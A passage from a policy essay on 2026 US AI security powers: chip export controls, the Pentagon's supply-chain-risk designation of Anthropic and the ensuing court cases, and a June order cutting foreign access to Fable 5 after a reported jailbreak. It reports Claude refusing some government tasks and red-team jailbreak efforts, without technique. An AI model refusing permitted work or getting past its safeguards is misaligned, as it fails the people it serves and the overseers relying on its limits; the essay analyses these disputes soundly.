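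There is less evidence that foreign customers changed what they buy. Singapore's national AI program builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and RUSI notes that Qwen is the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. The models are free to download, so their popularity may have little to do with distrust of Washington. The Asia Society analysis suggests that the June order pushed foreign companies to consider Chinese open models, which American officials cannot switch off. No published figures show how many allied customers left Anthropic.

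If many of them do switch, safety would suffer. An allied bank running a published Chinese model would be using a model that hadn't gone through the American system of testing before release, and the supplier couldn't withdraw the bank's copy if someone found a dangerous flaw.

Allied diplomacy changed less than industrial policy. Days after Trump's June executive order, European leaders met him and the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Evian. By RUSI's account, they didn't discuss the order. RUSI also contrasts the American approach with that of the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to models under powers set out in a published law. Allies can read that law and plan for it, but they can't do the same with the order's threshold because it is classified.

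### Have the controls given negotiators anything to use?

Contrary to this criticism, McGuire argues that tighter controls would make a safety agreement more likely. He expects that if China fell far enough behind, it would value even modest limits on American AI and would keep its own promises for fear that superior American models would detect cheating. Bessent has similarly said that the two countries wouldn't be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead.

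McGuire thinks controls could extend the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an 18-month lead requires an 11-fold advantage in compute, and a two-year lead requires a 25-fold one. He also estimates that China will make only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. That 50-fold gap would give a lead of 29 months, so his target would be arithmetically possible if Chinese laboratories had to rely on Chinese chips. But they would still have the American chips they already own, and could copy American methods.

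McGuire's political argument is less convincing than his arithmetic. A United States two years ahead would have little reason to accept limits on itself, and he doesn't explain why it would. He also wants to keep export controls out of the talks, as do MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Singer says Washington rejected a trade of chips for safety in 2024 and should reject it again. Washington has good reason to refuse, since it can't easily take back chips if China breaks its word. But if it will never trade the controls away, it can use them only as pressure.

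The Trump administration traded away some of the export controls on chips. It let Nvidia sell China the H20 and then the H200 in exchange for a share of the proceeds, and the terms it published included no safety commitment from China.

Defenders also argue, probably rightly, that an agreement on large training runs will need a way to find the chips. McGuire thinks any agreement with China today would be impossible to verify, and inspectors could hardly begin without knowing where the large clusters were. The Chip Security Act could help by making exporters track advanced chips abroad.

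Unlike tracking for export enforcement, verification would require both governments to accept it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Tracking that the United States installs to catch smugglers looks like surveillance to China. It also wouldn't cover Huawei's chips, which Chinese laboratories use more as American ones become harder to get. A treaty would need tracking that China helped design, and by December 2026 the public record of the AI dialogue included no discussion of that.

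The network of government testing institutes has a better record. Its members were the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, France, Kenya and the European Union. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, days after the Lima statement. By then, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had jointly tested an open model from Meta to learn why different testers get different results. The network continued its joint exercises after Trump returned to office, and in late 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes already had.

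These ties help allied governments compare results without each having to build every test alone. However, they came about more through civilian scientists than through security law, and they don't extend to China, the country whose cooperation matters most. Washington did not invite China to San Francisco, according to Geopolitechs. Membership also did not protect allies from export controls. The June order's wording covered British and Japanese citizens along with everyone else, and since November exporters other than exempt American companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore.

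## What happens when officials use these powers for other purposes?

The June order cut off allied users, but it was addressed to Anthropic, an American company that had worked closely with the security agencies. Anthropic had defended the chip controls, let the Commerce Department's testing center examine its models, and built a nuclear safeguard with the agency that maintains American warheads. In the first half of 2026, the Pentagon and then Commerce used security powers against it. Critics of the leverage argument warn that advocates who help build a power can't choose who will use it or for what.

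### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The military began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024, according to a court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

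In January 2026 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", without those exceptions, and Anthropic refused. The company held that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied, in remarks carried by the radio station WFMD, that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

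So the two sides were arguing mostly about who should decide. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes the best case for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. This is a serious objection, because a commander needs to know in advance what the software won't do. But it is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier, and the Pentagon could do that. OpenAI made a deal with the department within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

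The government did much more than end a contract. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that defense contractors could no longer do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth signed a determination that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, that national security required its removal and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

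### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage a product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
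| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026, with a permanent injunction | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and issued a final ruling against them in August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". Lin held that a company openly enforcing the limits in its contract was not an adversary committing sabotage. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. Thayer disagreed with the ruling but agreed with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review.

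The judges in Washington were more deferential from the start. In April they refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes their reasoning, which set "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war. (The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.)

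Their September decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the statute doesn't require a bad motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he cited tasks Claude had refused for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. The department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical system might "fail to engage". On free speech, he reached the opposite conclusion from Lin, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its advocacy.

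By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Both are true of every company that sells AI models to the government. The law firm asks whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send unprotected staff into a war zone would also be a supply-chain risk.

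Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the statute to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority was applying it to an American company that had openly built safety restrictions into its product.

Her objection matters more for AI safety than the fate of one contract does. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, partly because safety advocates asked them to. On the majority's reading, a refusal meant to prevent an accident can count as manipulation, just as a hidden back door would. A defense secretary still has to find that the risk is significant, so most safeguards will never lead to a designation. But a company negotiating with the Pentagon can no longer be sure which ones will.

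MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an October brief in which seventeen former national-security officials made a similar argument. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the decision four days before he signed the findings that were supposed to justify it. They also warned that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might bring a designation. The signers included Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Advisor, as well as officials from Republican administrations, but the best-known served Democratic presidents, which makes the brief easier for this administration to dismiss.

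The disagreement was technical as well as legal. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) traces the confrontation partly to different views of how to handle unreliable or misaligned models in military use. It argues that such failures may be more likely in war, where conditions differ from those in training and an enemy is trying to cause confusion. If so, Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons was partly a judgement about its product's defects, and the Pentagon would have had good reason to hear it.

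On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, and the designation remained in force for defense contracts.

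### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected cyberdefenders, infrastructure companies and researchers could use. Fable had heavy safeguards that blocked risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or passed them to an older model.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Rasser says the letter followed a 24-hour scramble. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a "jailbreak" (a way to get past Fable's safeguards), and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays another report, which links the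 concern to Britain's AI Security Institute. Four days before the order, the head of the institute's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had said they were making substantial progress towards a jailbreak that would work on almost any request. Both reports could be true, but neither comes from the government.

Commerce did not publish the letter or any finding. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern. The company had looked at the technique and thought the software flaws it exposed were minor, already known and discoverable with other public models, according to Thubron in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. It added that if cutting off everyone over a narrow jailbreak became the standard, all new releases would stop. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. Amazon's interests are less clear, because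 it sells competing models but is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. Without a published finding, outsiders can't tell whether the government stopped a dangerous product or overreacted to a routine bug report.

Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days. News Anyway and Thubron describe an earlier, partial return with nationality checks, which doesn't fit well with other reports from the same week that access was still off. The government had rescinded the directive by early July.

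### Does export law reach a hosted model?

Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on servers its developer controls and customers use it over the internet. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act and the deemed-export rule. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis that finds a problem with this approach. When a foreign national types a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, and the user doesn't see the weights.

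Officials could answer that the rules should apply when a foreigner gets working attack code from a model. That reasonable concern supports controlling certain outputs, but the order covered every use of the model, including drafting legal documents.

Legion LegalTech, a small Anthropic customer in San Jose, makes drafting software for lawyers and employs developers who live in Canada. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the company sued in Washington on 23 June to have the directive set aside, and said it would seek a preliminary order to stop its enforcement. Anthropic did not join the suit. It said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter, which is roughly what one would expect, since the government could switch off its product.

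Legion claimed that the order exceeded every statute that might support it. Ordinary court review is mostly unavailable for export licensing, so a challenger does better to argue that officials acted entirely outside their legal authority. Legion also argued that the emergency economic powers act could not authorise the order, because an amendment to it protects the exchange of informational materials. Finally, it relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. That doctrine had been central to the February case in which the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs.

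No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped its claims within days of the news that the government had withdrawn the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The government can therefore send another such letter with no adverse ruling to get around. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had asked what would stop officials from doing the same to OpenAI (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). If Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) are right in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, the administration had extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by 1 July.

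### A fast power with no standard

Someone who fears a dangerous model could see the June 2026 order as good news. Commerce sent a letter on a Friday, and two of the world's most capable models were offline the same day. No other American channel had ever done that, and neither California nor the testing center has the power to. If a deployed model were helping attackers take down hospitals, a government would want to act within hours, and the order showed that Washington can.

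The order required a licence only for foreigners, but everyone else lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked nationality could have kept serving Americans, including criminals using the jailbreak. The same power would be no use against a model whose weights were already public.

The ban could also hinder repairs to the safeguards, since it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser say such a ban bars most engineers at American laboratories from using their own best models, because up to 70% of technical staff there are foreign-born. That figure probably overstates the share affected, as many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and export rules don't normally treat permanent residents as foreign persons. Even a much smaller share would include people a company needs to fix safeguards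 that have just failed.

The objection to the order is that nobody could know beforehand what would trigger it or end it. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. RUSI asks who sets the limits on access, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied it. In June, a cabinet secretary set the limits, there were no published criteria, and the recourse was a lawsuit by a customer. Rules make companies safer partly by specifying what to fix, but all a developer could learn from this shutdown about avoiding the next one was to stay on good terms with the administration.

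Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a liar with "a god-complex", and some observers saw the June order as retaliation. The evidence is mixed. Officials extended the restrictions to OpenAI, which suggests they were worried about more than one company, and they withdrew the order fairly quickly. But Trump said after the G7 summit in June that Anthropic was no longer a national-security threat, and his lawyers were still defending the supply-chain designation in November. Those positions are hard to reconcile, and using a power this inconsistently invites suspicion of revenge, whether or not the suspicion is justified.

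The government punished Anthropic in March for restrictions the company built into its model, and in June because users could reportedly get around such restrictions. The two actions came from different departments and had different rationales. Developers could learn very little from them about how cautious the government wanted them to be.

On balance, the June episode supports the claim that security law can interrupt a commercial AI service very quickly, but it doesn't show that officials will interrupt the right one. For advocates who want dangerous models stopped, choosing the right service matters at least as much as being able to interrupt it quickly, and because the finding is secret, it is impossible to judge whether officials chose correctly in this case.

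### Did advocates build these powers?

Safety advocates mostly did not create the laws that officials used against Anthropic, which weakens the objection. The fiscal 2019 defense act, which contained the Export Control Reform Act, also made section 3252 permanent. The other procurement law followed in December 2018. Lawmakers that year were thinking about Huawei and the Russian software company Kaspersky, and CSET did not yet exist.

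Advocates bear more responsibility for the idea that a frontier model is a strategic good, like a missile part. Some of them supported the Biden administration's export control on model weights, and many described advanced AI as a potential weapon. Officials acted on a version of that idea in June. But the Pentagon didn't need that idea in March, when it treated Claude as software from an uncooperative supplier.

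Defenders can add that the powers would exist even if safety advocates had stayed away, and that it is better to have people who understand AI inside an agency when it uses them. Both points are true, but no public account describes anyone inside Commerce persuading Lutnick to ask for a second opinion before he sent the letter.

Supporters can also say that officials abuse civilian powers. A president could push the Federal Trade Commission to investigate a company he dislikes. But civilian agencies normally have to give reasons that a court can examine, while judges tend to accept the executive's word on national security, as the appeals court in Washington largely did. Lin's ruling shows that this deference has limits, but Anthropic waited nearly six months for it and then lost on the other statute.

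The objection therefore applies mostly to powers that advocates are still seeking. Under the American AI Security Act, an administration could use the NSA's hold on releases to keep a dangerous model off the market, or to make a developer remove a restriction on surveillance that hindered the agency. Whether it could succeed in the second would depend on how precisely Congress defined the grounds for a recommendation and who could appeal.

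### A review agency set up by statute

Rasser proposed his review agency in response to the June order. He distinguishes two problems. The government resorts to unsuitable emergency tools when its evaluator has no legal authority, and it issues orders based on untested claims when it has authority but no credible evaluator. He wants Congress to create both the evaluator and the legal authority, and to give the courts a say over the result.

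The government would carry the burden of proof throughout. If the agency imposed a temporary order after a 72-hour emergency review, it would have to give the developer a written determination within 30 days. If officials missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

Under this proposal, Amazon's claim would have been reviewed by about 15 June. If the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic said, the agency might have required a patch and some monitoring, and Fable would have stayed online. If it was serious, the agency could have restricted access and demanded repairs, with written reasons due by mid-July. The actual shutdown was over by then, so the proposal would not necessarily be quicker. Its advantage would be that the developer, its customers and a judge could read why the government had acted.

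To guard against capture by industry or politicians, the plan would give the agency's leaders fixed terms, protect its funding, and limit moves between the agency and the companies it oversees. Congress would have to renew the agency's mandate periodically after an outside audit, and several accredited evaluators would compete to do the testing. Rasser replies to people who fear capture that the June process was already worse, because a rival's chief executive spoke privately with a cabinet secretary and two models became unavailable.

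That comparison is persuasive about June, but the proposal would leave the government's existing powers in place. Unless Congress also stopped Commerce from using export law on hosted models, a secretary who wanted to act quickly could ignore the agency and send another letter. The agency also would not have helped Anthropic in March, because the Pentagon was deciding what to buy and from whom. Congress would have to narrow the procurement statute, for example by requiring evidence of hostile intent, as Henderson's reading of the law suggests.

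The people who favour such an agency have interests in it. Rasser works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded, and he has been an executive at two AI startups. He wants foreign customers to keep buying American AI and argues that a trusted American review would be a selling point. He hopes allied governments will eventually accept its results in place of their own tests.

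Anthropic would gain as well. In an essay shortly before the shutdown, Amodei endorsed mandatory testing before release and government power to block unsafe models, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's power over drugs. The FDA publishes its standards and explains its refusals, so the power the administration then used on his company was much cruder, although Graylin and Rosenwasser write that it was exactly the authority he had endorsed. A company that has just lost its best products for 18 days has good commercial reasons to prefer a predictable regulator, and a large company can afford the reviews more easily than a new competitor can. Rasser says his argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's policy preferences and that every frontier developer should face the same process.
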